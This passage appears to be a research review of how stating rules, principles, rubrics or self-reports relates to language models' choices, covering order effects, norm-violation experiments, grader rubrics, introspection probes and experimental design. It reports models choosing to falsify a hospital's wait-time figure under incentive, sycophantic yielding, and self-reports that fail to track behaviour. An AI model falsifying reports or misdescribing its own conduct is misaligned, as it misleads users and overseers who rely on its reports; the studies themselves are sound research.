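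The changes in the prior are harder to justify, because the share of doctors who perform surgery isn't evidence of how many doctors are men. Claude's average prior rose by 13 points and people's by 6. When Claude gave the prior first, its median answer was exactly 50%. Perhaps it answered as if the question were about treating men and women equally, and answering questions about percentages first led it to use employment statistics instead. No group answered unrelated questions about percentages first, so the experiment can't test this.

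GPT-4o's results need more caution. Its average prior rose by one percentage point when the likelihoods came first, but its median fell from 73% to 70%, so its prior did not clearly shift. GPT-4o also initially refused to estimate the likelihoods when a conversation began with them. Vitali and Banaji got it to answer by adding an instruction to give its best guess, which they used only in that order. The extra instruction may partly explain the change in its posterior.

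On a measure based on ranks, order affected Claude's posteriors most (0.74), then GPT-4o's (0.54) and people's least (0.33). But whether GPT-4o or people seem more sensitive to order depends on the scale. GPT-4o's average moved by only 3 points, while people's moved by 10. GPT-4o still scores higher on the rank measure because its answers vary much less than people's, so a smaller shift is enough to change how they rank. In log-odds, the two shifts are nearly equal, at about 0.7 each.

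A second study replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, and surgery with talking to air traffic control. The order again changed both models' probabilities, but it had no detectable effect on the 348 people in the comparison group. Vitali and Banaji present sensitivity to order in this study as a difference between the models and people, but people had clearly shown it in the hospital problem, so it is too early to say that they are immune.

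## Language models that state a rule or norm before acting

A rule that a model states before acting implies what it ought to choose, and so gives it a reason for its next answer, whereas an earlier Yes or No can change that answer without giving a reason for it. The ideal experiment would compare a filler arm with a rule-first arm in which the model states its own rule. No study here does exactly that, but several come close.

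### The same case, judged and acted on

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked open models to act in a situation and, in a separate conversation, to judge what somebody else in the same situation should do. In one scenario, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait, which was 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for waits under 30 minutes, and Dana's director says the bonus covers three jobs, including hers. Staff filled in two weeks of the data by hand, and nobody outside the office has seen the raw files. Dana can report 38 minutes with a note about the missing data, adjust the hand-filled hours and report 29, or ask for an extension.

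OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model from the research institute Ai2, gave the verdict that Dana should report 38. When the prompt included "You are Dana", the model reported 29 in 20 of 32 runs.

The two answers differ in format as well as in who is acting, because the model reasoned in writing before its verdict but had to choose as Dana with a single letter. To allow for this, every scenario also has a version without the pressure, in which ordinary details replace the bonus, the threatened jobs and the unseen files. The table gives OLMo-3's average probability of choosing the option that violates the norm across 136 scenarios. These scenarios were selected based on the model's choices, mostly because those choices varied between runs.

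| | Choosing as the person | Giving a verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

About two-thirds of the gap remains when nothing is at stake. The pressure adds only 0.054, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.086.

Reblitz-Richardson also ran five models on a wider set of 586 scenarios, this time with both answers given as single letters. Pressure added 0.018 to the gap in OLMo-3 and 0.028 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It added nothing detectable in Ai2's Tulu 3, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning off. The result for Qwen2.5 is less clear on the scenarios that tempted it most. The test could have detected a large effect in any of the models, because all five shifted by about 0.5 or more when a system prompt ordered the violation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 share a pretrained model, so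 the difference between them must come from later training.

### Thinking about the stakes or restating the facts

Reblitz-Richardson then tested whether writing something first changed the choices of the two models with a gap. In one arm, the model reasoned about what was at stake before it chose. In the other, the filler arm, it restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. The model could write up to 512 tokens in either arm, and then Reblitz-Richardson forced an answer and recorded the probability of each option.

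| Change in the probability of the violating option | OLMo-3 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, compared with restating | −0.077 | −0.350 |
| Reasoning, compared with a restatement cut off early | −0.112 | −0.320 |
| Reasoning for at most 64 tokens, compared with restating | +0.024 (not significant) | −0.205 |
| Reasoning, compared with restating, without pressure | −0.052 | −0.208 |

Both arms had the same length limit, so the difference in the first row comes from the content of the models' writing rather than its length.

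The measured effect of reasoning was more than four times as large for Llama-3.1 as for OLMo-3, but Reblitz-Richardson declines to compare the two numbers. Llama-3.1 finished its reasoning within 512 tokens in 90% of runs and OLMo-3 in only 8%, so most of OLMo-3's choices came before it had finished reasoning. When OLMo-3 had 2,048 tokens on 16 of the scenarios, its choice changed on four, not all in the same direction. Each model also had its own set of scenarios, selected based on its own choices.

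The models also had different baselines. In OLMo-3, the probability of the violating option after reasoning was 72% of its value after restating. In Llama-3.1, it was 30%. Together with the first row of the table, these ratios imply that the probability fell from about 0.28 after restating to 0.20 after reasoning in OLMo-3, and from about 0.50 to 0.15 in Llama-3.1.

Without pressure, the corresponding shares were almost the same, at 73% and 32%. Reasoning seems to have made the models less willing to break the norm in general, rather than just cancelling the effect of the incentive. But the intervals are wide, and up to a third of the effect in OLMo-3, or two-fifths in Llama-3.1, could still be specific to pressure.

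### One sentence that names the norm

Reblitz-Richardson also ran an arm, only on OLMo-3, in which the restatement opened with one sentence beginning "The norm at stake here is". This lowered the probability of the violating option by 0.025 compared with the plain restatement (interval 0.016 to 0.034). That is about a third of the 0.077 effect of reasoning, though the interval for this share is wide (0.18 to 0.64). The share also depends on the control, and falls to 22% when the comparison is with the 0.112 effect of reasoning measured against the restatement that was cut off early.

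Reblitz-Richardson concludes that naming the norm has about a third of the effect that reasoning has. The comparison of sizes is right, but it doesn't show that a third of the reasoning effect comes from naming the norm. The reasoning may have worked mostly in another way, such as by bringing up the people a false report would harm.

This is still the best evidence that a stated norm can change a model's choice, since the two arms differ by little more than a sentence. But the norm in that sentence was the one the scenario was built around, not a rule the model came up with. If OLMo-3 had written its own rule as Dana, it might have put protecting colleagues' jobs first, and then been more likely to report 29 minutes.

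### When following the rule does harm

In nearly all of these scenarios, the option that follows the norm is also the less harmful one, so a model that chooses the honest report after reasoning may be following a rule or avoiding harm. To separate these explanations, Reblitz-Richardson built 264 scenarios in which following a written approval procedure lets a third party suffer a loss. For example, a caretaker might need a signature before shutting off a valve while water pours into the shop next door. The model can follow the procedure, break it openly to prevent the loss, or contact the approver, which follows the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. Two AI raters from different companies agreed that following the rule was the more harmful course in every scenario.

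As before, reasoning made both models less likely to break the rule than restating the facts did, even though breaking it now protected someone. The probability of breaking the rule was 0.076 lower in OLMo-3 and 0.050 lower in Llama-3.1. OLMo-3 became more likely to follow the rule, by 0.123, and less likely to contact the approver. Llama-3.1 became more likely to contact the approver, by 0.071, and less likely to follow the rule, by 0.022.

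OLMo-3's reasoning therefore seems to follow the rule even when the rule does harm. Llama-3.1's result is more mixed. Its fall was about a seventh of the 0.350 fall in the original scenarios, and the model moved to a compromise, which is consistent with weighing the harm against the rule. But the two sets of scenarios also differ in other ways, so the smaller effect may have another cause.

GPT-OSS-20B shifted further. The table compares its choices on 258 of the scenarios with its reasoning off and on.

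| Choice | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule | 27 | 84 |
| Contact the approver | 91 | 109 |
| Break the rule to prevent the loss | 140 | 65 |

Of the 44 choices that switched directly between following and breaking the rule, 42 switched to following it. This comparison has no condition with filler text, so the extra text itself may explain some of the change. Reblitz-Richardson checked ten of the scenarios by hand and would have broken the rule in nine.

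Reasoning may have made the models more reluctant to intervene rather than more attached to rules. These scenarios can't separate the two explanations, because breaking the rule requires intervening and following it does not. Scenarios in which the rule requires an intervention that causes harm would help distinguish them.

### A principle of the model's own

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this reluctance in *OMIT the Action*, and one of their experimental conditions is close to a rule-first condition. Omission bias is a preference for doing nothing, whatever the result. In one of their scenarios, you have hit a deer with your car and it is suffering. In one version, a friend will put it down if you say so, and the question is whether to tell the friend to go ahead. In the other, the friend is about to put it down, and the question is whether to intervene. Someone who wants the deer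 put down should answer Yes and then No, and someone who doesn't should answer No and then Yes. A model that answers No both times prefers inaction, whichever outcome it leads to.

Lee and colleagues gave eight models 218 such pairs, sending each version in a separate request. In the principle arm, the model first stated its general moral position in one sentence, without using "yes", "no" or the verb in the question, and then applied it. The table shows averages across the models.

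| Before the final answer, the model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Reasoned step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Stated a principle | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Gave a tentative answer and argued against it | 40% | 5% | 54% |
| Gave a tentative answer and imagined the reverse version | 57% | 1% | 42% |

The average for the principle arm includes one outlier, Llama-3.1-8B. In this model, stating a principle raised the share of double No answers from 49% to 90%, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 38%. Perhaps the model wrote principles such as "avoid causing harm", which can justify doing nothing in either version. Among the other seven models, the average share fell from 27% to 11% whether they stated a principle or reasoned step by step. For most of these models, asking for a principle had about the same effect as asking for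 step-by-step reasoning.

A lower share of double No answers isn't always an improvement either. When Llama-3.1-70B stated a principle first, its double No answers fell from 11% to 1%, but its double Yes answers rose from 5% to 19%, so it became slightly less consistent overall.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to "No" early will go on to justify it, and that stating a principle helps because it comes before any answer. But the comparison doesn't isolate order, because the models that gave a tentative answer first also wrote about different things, such as the best case for the opposite answer. Researchers could test the explanation by having a model give a tentative answer, state a principle, and then answer again.

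Lee and colleagues' analysis of the step-by-step replies also casts doubt on whether principles were what helped. It covered cases in which a model had answered No twice without reasoning. Some sort of moral principle appeared in 61% of the replies when the model became consistent, in 62% when it switched to Yes for both, and in 45% when it stayed with No for both. Principles were therefore more common when the answers changed, but about equally common whether or not the new answers were consistent.

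The experiment has no filler arm, so it can't separate the effect of stating a principle from the effect of writing anything at all. The models also read the case before they stated a principle, and they wrote a new principle for each version. A model could therefore endorse one principle when the friend was waiting and another when the friend was about to act.

### Values stated in one conversation and choices made in another

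Other researchers ask for the principle and the choice in separate conversations, which shows whether the two agree but not whether stating the principle changes the choice. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models 23 general questions in ten wordings each, then gave them specific choices involving the same principles. If a model endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half of its choices, its deviation is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out.

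Some of these deviations are not contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but then declined to swerve a car into two people to save five. A person could hold both views, since the general question was only about sacrificing one life.

Gu and colleagues used a fresh conversation for each question because, they say, a model that has stated a principle often adjusts its later answers to fit it. A rule-first arm would measure this effect, but they treat it as a problem to avoid and give no figures for it. The study also has no filler arm, which it would need only if it had a rule-first arm.

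In *Mind the Gap*, a study of 24 models, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed models their own stated values before they chose. They first asked the models which of two values matters more, for many pairs drawn from 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values from the answers. They made a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Then they gave the dilemmas again, with the model's own stated ranking in the system prompt.

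This did not reliably bring the choices closer to the ranking. A few small models, such as Gemma-3-4B, improved modestly, but many got worse, including the Claude models. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and others in which a similar prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. A list of 16 may therefore be too long to apply.

Despite the null result, the prompt must have changed some of the models' choices where agreement fell, because the models gave their most probable answer every time. Those changes weren't in the direction the ranking implied. Without a filler arm, we can't tell whether unrelated text of the same length would have changed the choices as much.

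The rankings may also have been unreliable. When asked to compare two values, the models could answer that it depends or that the two matter equally, and they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. Only the remaining answers counted toward the rankings. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model chose one value over the other in a tenth of them, its ranking would be based on 12 comparisons.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026), reasoning made models' advice match their stated values less closely. Four models first rated whether each of ten values, such as security or achievement, should be encouraged when advising someone about a dilemma. In separate requests, they gave advice either immediately or after four written steps of reasoning. Another model then scored which values the advice favoured. The results for 500 dilemmas are below, on a scale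 where 1 is a perfect match and random answers score about 0.30.

| Model | Advice at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |

GPT-4o's reasoning often brought up values such as achievement and power that then disappeared from its advice. This study has no filler arm either.

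Three of these studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with different results. Thinking about the stakes made it much less likely to break a norm, stating a principle made it far more likely to recommend doing nothing, and structured reasoning made its advice slightly less consistent with its stated values. The effect of what the model writes first therefore varies with what it is asked to write and what the researchers measure.

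### Criteria written before grading

Researchers often use language models to grade the answers of other models. This is a useful setting for studying rules stated in advance, because the grades can be checked against human judgments of which answer is better. The grader may first write a rubric, or list of criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a typical procedure, in which the grader reads only the user's request, writes four to seven questions to ask of any answer, and then uses them to choose between two answers. Like the participants in the experiments on commitment, the grader has to set its criteria before it sees what it will judge.

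*RubricBench* (2026) compares language models as graders when they have no rubric, a rubric they wrote themselves, or one written by people. Writing their own rubric raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 19 for DeepSeek. The best graders using their own rubrics only reached the high 50s, compared with about 50% for guessing randomly between two answers. With human rubrics, accuracy reached about 85%.

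None of these conditions has the grader write filler text before deciding, so the gain from a self-written rubric may partly come from writing more. But human rubrics are also lists of criteria and lead to much better grades, so the content of the criteria must matter a great deal. On safety questions, graders with their own rubrics were right only 25–30% of the time, well below chance. Human rubrics, which spell out when the right answer is a refusal, brought accuracy above 90%. A grader that leaves this out of its rubric may consistently prefer the more helpful answer to a dangerous request.

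*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a grader can't apply a criterion that its rubric lacks. The paper attributes the difficulty mainly to choosing which criteria to keep from a larger pool, not to thinking of them.

One remedy is to let the grader see the answers before it writes the criteria. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) trains graders to do this, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that criteria based on a comparison of the two answers work substantially better than criteria based on the request alone. The answers presumably reveal differences the grader would not have anticipated.

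A grader that sees the answers before choosing its criteria may choose criteria that suit the answer it already prefers. Better average accuracy doesn't rule this out. Researchers could test for it by showing a grader the same two answers with different authors' names attached and checking whether its criteria change to suit the author it prefers.

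## What a language model's report on itself measures

A rubric or a stated norm can improve a model's answers whether or not it describes how the model would otherwise have decided. A self-report, however, is supposed to describe something that existed before the question, so to check it, a researcher needs to know what that was and whether asking changed it. Researchers have to infer this from choices when they study people, but with an open model they can also measure its internal state before and after the question.

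### Measuring a state before and after the question

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight instruction-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared these ratings with readings from probes. A probe is a direction in a model's internal state that researchers treat as a measure of some property, like the direction Armstrong found for Yes and No.

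To build the probe for wellbeing, they had a model answer 20 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is, once under instructions to be happy and once under instructions to be sad. They averaged the internal state over each set of replies and subtracted one average from the other, giving less weight to numbers that vary a lot anyway. The reading at any token is the state's position along the resulting direction. If a state had only two numbers and the direction were (0.6, 0.8), a state of (5, 2) would give a reading of

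0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6,

while a state of (1, 2) would give 2.2, which is less happy. "Happy" here means only that the state resembles the one behind cheerful replies. Martorell and Bianchi take no position on whether models feel anything.

They checked the probes by pushing the model's state one way or the other along each direction while it wrote. Another model then picked which of the two replies was meant to sound happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive. It was right in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the concept, compared with 50% for guessing.

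Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a model playing the user. After every reply, Martorell and Bianchi added a rating question to a copy of the conversation, so the questions could not affect later turns. They calculated the rating as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For example, a model that gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 6 a probability of 0.3 has a rating of 5.3.

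They took one reading over the reply before the rating question and another at the token where the answer begins. For comparison, they took a third where the model's reply begins when the user makes an ordinary remark instead of asking the question. This third reading works like a judgment-only arm because the two conversations are the same up to the user's last message.

The rating question moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, but a question about how long the model's last reply was moved it just as far. Questions about how formal the reply was, how the model had felt while writing it, how the assistant seemed, and how the user seemed moved it almost as far, with medians of at least 2.8.

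The table shows averages across the eight models. The middle columns show how many standard deviations the rating rises when the reading rises by one standard deviation. The last column shows how much the rating changes from pushing the state down to pushing it up along the probe's direction.

| Concept | Shift in the reading after the question, in standard deviations | Link between rating and reading before the question | Link between rating and reading after the question | Change in the rating when pushed, in points |
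|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −2.8 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Interest | −5.3 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.9 |
| Focus | −1.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

I think a more ordinary explanation for the first column is at least as likely as the question having worsened the model's mood.

 

The questions may mostly have changed the kind of reply the model was preparing. All six told the model to output only a number, and the reading at the start of a reply partly reflects the reply to come, which in this case was a bare number with no warmth or curiosity in it. The reading for interest fell furthest, and the instructions that produced the bored replies for the interest probe had also told the model to keep its responses minimal. Asking for an unrelated number, such as the sum of 3 and 4, would help test this explanation. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes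 may measure something closer to expressed feeling than to an independent inner state.

### What the ratings follow

Whatever the shift consists of, the reading after it explained 8.4% of the variation in ratings across all models and concepts, compared with 1.0% for the reading before it. Over the ten turns, the average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the readings taken before the question fell.

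The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Pushing the state is a better test of whether it influences the rating. This changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. But pushes in random directions could also change the ratings, by nearly 4 points in the smallest Llama model. In the two Llama models where Martorell and Bianchi tested random directions, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of the 20 random ones in only four of eight tests. Some of the change in ratings may therefore come from disturbing the model in any direction.

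In one of these models, Llama 3.2 3B, they also varied when they pushed. Pushing only before the question changed the wellbeing rating by about 0.01 points, even though it moved the reading over the last reply by at least nine times its usual standard deviation. Pushing only from the question onward changed the rating by 0.47 points, about as much as pushing throughout. Results for interest and impulsivity were similar. For focus, the early push had 29% of the full effect, so the model may have partly used its earlier state for that rating.

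The ratings also don't seem specific to the concept being rated. A rating was most strongly linked to its own concept's probe in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected by chance. A model's rating of its own happiness also tended to rise and fall with its rating of the user's happiness.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that the ratings mostly track the model's state after the question, and that nobody should use them to measure the earlier state without first showing that they track it. Larger models did no better, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

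Asking for confidence seems to disturb models less. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 models to give each answer with a confidence score from 0 to 10. Martorell and Bianchi report that removing the confidence request barely changed the answer probabilities of the instruction-tuned models. But the scores were still poor reports of the probability the model gave its answer. The correlation between the two averaged only 0.135 within a typical set of questions, partly because many models gave nearly every answer a high score.

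### Weights trained in through examples

Attribute weights are easier to check than moods because a model's choices reveal them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini new attribute weights and then asked the models to report them.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each attribute got a random weight between −100 and +100. The researchers then trained both models on 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all. The training examples showed the options and the choice, but not the weights.

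Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and ignore the other three attributes. Condo A scores 0.9 for height and 0.8 for area, and condo B scores 0.5 and 0.2. Then

A = 80 × 0.9 − 40 × 0.8 = 40

B = 80 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.2 = 32,

so Macbeth takes A. Someone relying on common sense would guess that he likes large condos, and would be wrong.

The models made 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were now using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without letting them state a choice.

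| Correlation between reported weights and weights used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row compares the untrained models' reports with the weights the trained models used. Because the value in that row is close to zero, common sense can't explain much of the accuracy in the second row. For the third row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

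The model made each choice and each report in a separate context. If Macbeth's 50 choices had been in the context when the model reported his weights, it could have noticed that he nearly always took the condo with higher ceilings and reported a high weight for ceiling height. Anyone reading the same conversation could have done that, just as the observers in Morris and colleagues' studies worked out other people's weights from their choices. Since the model couldn't see the earlier choices, the information in its reports must have come from what it learned in training. The separate contexts also meant that the reports could not affect the choices.

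Even with separate contexts, a model might imagine a few choices without writing them down and work out the weights it reports from those.

Training on reports also improved the models' reports about 100 new decision-makers whose weights the researchers had not trained into the models, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense about Jean Valjean could guide both the choices and the reports. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to use the reporting scale.

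### Knowing a fact about oneself

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they doubt that it shows introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have made the model choose condos with high ceilings and also stored the fact that Macbeth likes high ceilings. When asked for the weights, the model could retrieve this fact without monitoring any decision. Plunkett and colleagues raise a similar possibility and don't claim that the models introspect.

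The manager could do the same. She may know from years of hiring that she is hard on applicants with gaps between jobs, and say so without noticing what influenced her decision today. Her report would usually be right, but it would be wrong on a day when she excused a gap because the applicant came from her home town.

One could test models in a similar way. Suppose something earlier in a conversation cuts the weight a model gives to ceiling height from 80 to 40. A model that monitors its decision should report about 40, while one that retrieves a stored fact should still report 80. Plunkett and colleagues' models always spoke for a named character, so one could also ask them about that character in the third person, such as what Macbeth cares about. If they answered as accurately as they did when speaking as Macbeth, their reports might be no different from what they know about anyone else.

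One of the two conditions Singh and colleagues set for introspection in a strong sense is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. Plunkett and colleagues' results meet this condition if an outsider sees only one context. But an outsider who could ask the model for many choices could estimate the weights from those choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

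Some other apparent successes do not meet this condition. In one experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, models read short descriptions of good and bad behaviour and learned from examples to predict labels computed from their own internal activity during the reading. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input words predicted one set of these labels at least as well as the models did.

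The other condition is that the model must represent its state as its own, rather than just react to it. Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large. The rule could be very accurate without monitoring anything in their sense. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a model meets this condition, and they offer no direct test for it.

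Singh and colleagues tested whether models that detect a change to their internal state know what kind of change it was. In an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, models could sometimes tell when a researcher had added a concept to their internal state. Singh and colleagues added trials that changed only the prompt, by insisting that the model was obsessed with some concept. In one version, Llama-3.1-70B correctly identified 40% of the internal changes, but attributed 38% to the prompt and noticed nothing in most of the rest. It may have detected that something was unusual without being able to tell what had changed.

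### A causal link from state to report

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding definition: a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. When they prompted Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe how it had done so, its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't have done. They think Gemini was imitating how human writers talk about their work.

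They also asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. At a low temperature, it correctly judged that the setting was low because its recent responses had been consistent and focused. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection, since the temperature affected the text and the text affected the report. (At a high temperature, it denied having such a setting.)

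Plunkett and colleagues used separate contexts, which kept a model from inferring its weights from its own earlier choices. A model that made this inference would meet Comșa and Shanahan's definition, although any reader of those choices could infer the same thing. A report based on a stored fact may not meet the definition. If training produced both the weights and the fact, the two would agree even if the weights had no influence on the report.

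The state also has to cause the report. When the manager wrote "reliability" before rating, the report influenced the state instead.

When Martorell and Bianchi changed the model's state, its rating changed too, which is some evidence that the state affects the rating. But the definition also requires the rating to be accurate, and most of the ratings were linked more strongly to another concept's probe than to their own.

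### Reporting first and acting in the same conversation

Plunkett and colleagues kept reports and choices separate, so their results can't show whether reporting a weight changes later choices. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They used questionnaires to ask 11 models about particular behaviours, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game. They then gave the models the task itself, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

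The other tasks measured sycophancy (here, giving in to a group's opinion), honesty about confidence, and stereotyped associations. Each model did each task under 54 combinations of settings and questionnaire versions. The last column of the table compares a model's behaviour after the questionnaire with its behaviour without it.

| Task | Correlation of report and behaviour, same conversation | Correlation of report and behaviour, separate conversations | Correlation of behaviour with and without the questionnaire |
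|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the models' reports predicted their behaviour only when the reports were in the context. The reports were fairly similar in the two arrangements, with a correlation of 0.59, so the difference came mainly from changes in behaviour. Some models' behaviour changed drastically. For Qwen 235B, the correlation between behaviour with and without the questionnaire was −0.96, which is hard to attribute to chance. Stereotyped associations hardly changed, and models that said they intended to avoid bias showed more of it in both arrangements.

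Putting the report first did not always make behaviour match it better. Averaged over the tasks, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's reports and its behaviour was 0.38 when both were in the same conversation and 0.66 when they were in separate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was −0.53 in the same conversation, so it tended to do the opposite of what it had said.

Kocielnik and colleagues also found that general personality questionnaires predicted almost nothing, and they recommend asking about specific behaviours instead. But that may not be enough. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used 300 questions written for language models, about habits such as refusing too often or agreeing too readily, and the models' reports still did not track their behaviour.

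It is unclear which part of the questionnaire changed the sycophantic behaviour. Different versions described opposite policies, and Kocielnik and colleagues think that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it. The wording could have shaped both the report and the behaviour, even if the model's own answers had no effect. Keeping the questions the same and replacing the answers, as Armstrong did with Yes and No, would separate the effect of the answers from that of the wording. The reports were also about intentions and attitudes, so the experiment can't show whether a model that has just reported a weight of 80 for ceiling height would then use that weight when choosing condos.

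## Designing a study that separates reading a decision from changing it

A study of rule reports has to test whether asking for the report changed the judgment, and whether the report describes the judgment people would have made without being asked for it. The four groups of managers are enough for the first test. The second takes more planning, because the obvious method favours reports that have changed the judgment.

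### Turning averages into estimates

Suppose 200 managers in each arm rate the same applicant. The average rating is 5.0 in the judgment-only arm, 5.1 in the filler arm and 5.6 in the rule-first arm. Write O, F and R for these averages. Then

reactivity = R − O = 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6

effect of stating a rule = R − F = 5.6 − 5.1 = 0.5.

The remaining 0.1 is F − O, the effect of doing some other writing before giving a rating.

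These averages would come out slightly different with other managers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

1.5 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.15,

and a 95% interval extends about 0.29 either side of the estimate. The effect of stating a rule is therefore somewhere between 0.21 and 0.79, which is clearly above zero. The effect of the filler is between −0.19 and 0.39, so it could be zero, but it could also be most of the size of the rule's effect.

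It would be a mistake to conclude that the filler did nothing. With 200 managers per arm, a true effect of 0.1 would reach significance only about one time in ten. To detect it 80% of the time, the office would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5/0.1)² ≈ 3,500

managers per arm, compared with about 140 for an effect of 0.5. An office that wants to show that the filler hardly matters should decide in advance how large an effect would matter, then run the kind of equivalence test that Godfroid and Spino recommend. If it chooses 0.3 and the true effect is zero, it needs about 430 managers per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger.

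Comparing averages can also miss reactivity that goes in both directions. Suppose stating a rule raises half the ratings by a point and lowers the other half by a point, regardless of what the managers would otherwise have given. R − O is then zero, but the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8. With 200 managers per arm, comparing the standard deviations would detect this about three times out of four.

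Another danger is that different people may drop out of each arm, since people may leave a study that asks too much of them. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) warn of this in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of recommendations for medical trials.

Suppose a fifth of the managers in the rule-first arm quit when they see the writing task. They would have averaged 4.0 and the others 5.25, so the arm's average rises from 5.0 to 5.25 although nobody has changed a rating. An equally tedious filler task should drive away similar people, but the office still needs to report how many managers left each arm.

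### Solomon's four groups

The psychologist Richard Solomon published the classic design for this sort of problem in 1949. Researchers often test people before and after a treatment, such as a course of lessons, and the first test may change how people respond to the treatment. Solomon's design randomly assigns people to four groups. One gets the first test and the treatment, one gets only the first test, one gets only the treatment, and one gets neither. Everybody takes the final test.

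A rule report can replace the first test, and a feature of the case can replace the treatment. As a new example, suppose the office varies whether the applicant comes from the manager's home town, with 200 managers in each of the four groups, and gets these average ratings.

| | From elsewhere | From her home town | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment-only | 5.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Rule-first | 5.3 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

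Stating a rule cut the advantage of coming from the home town by 0.6. Comparing the arms without regard to home town would miss this reactivity, because both rows average 5.5. The 0.6 interaction has a standard error of 0.21, compared with 0.15 for a simple difference, because it combines four averages instead of two. Detecting an interaction therefore takes twice as many managers per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on commitment had the same structure, with the applicant's sex in place of the home town.

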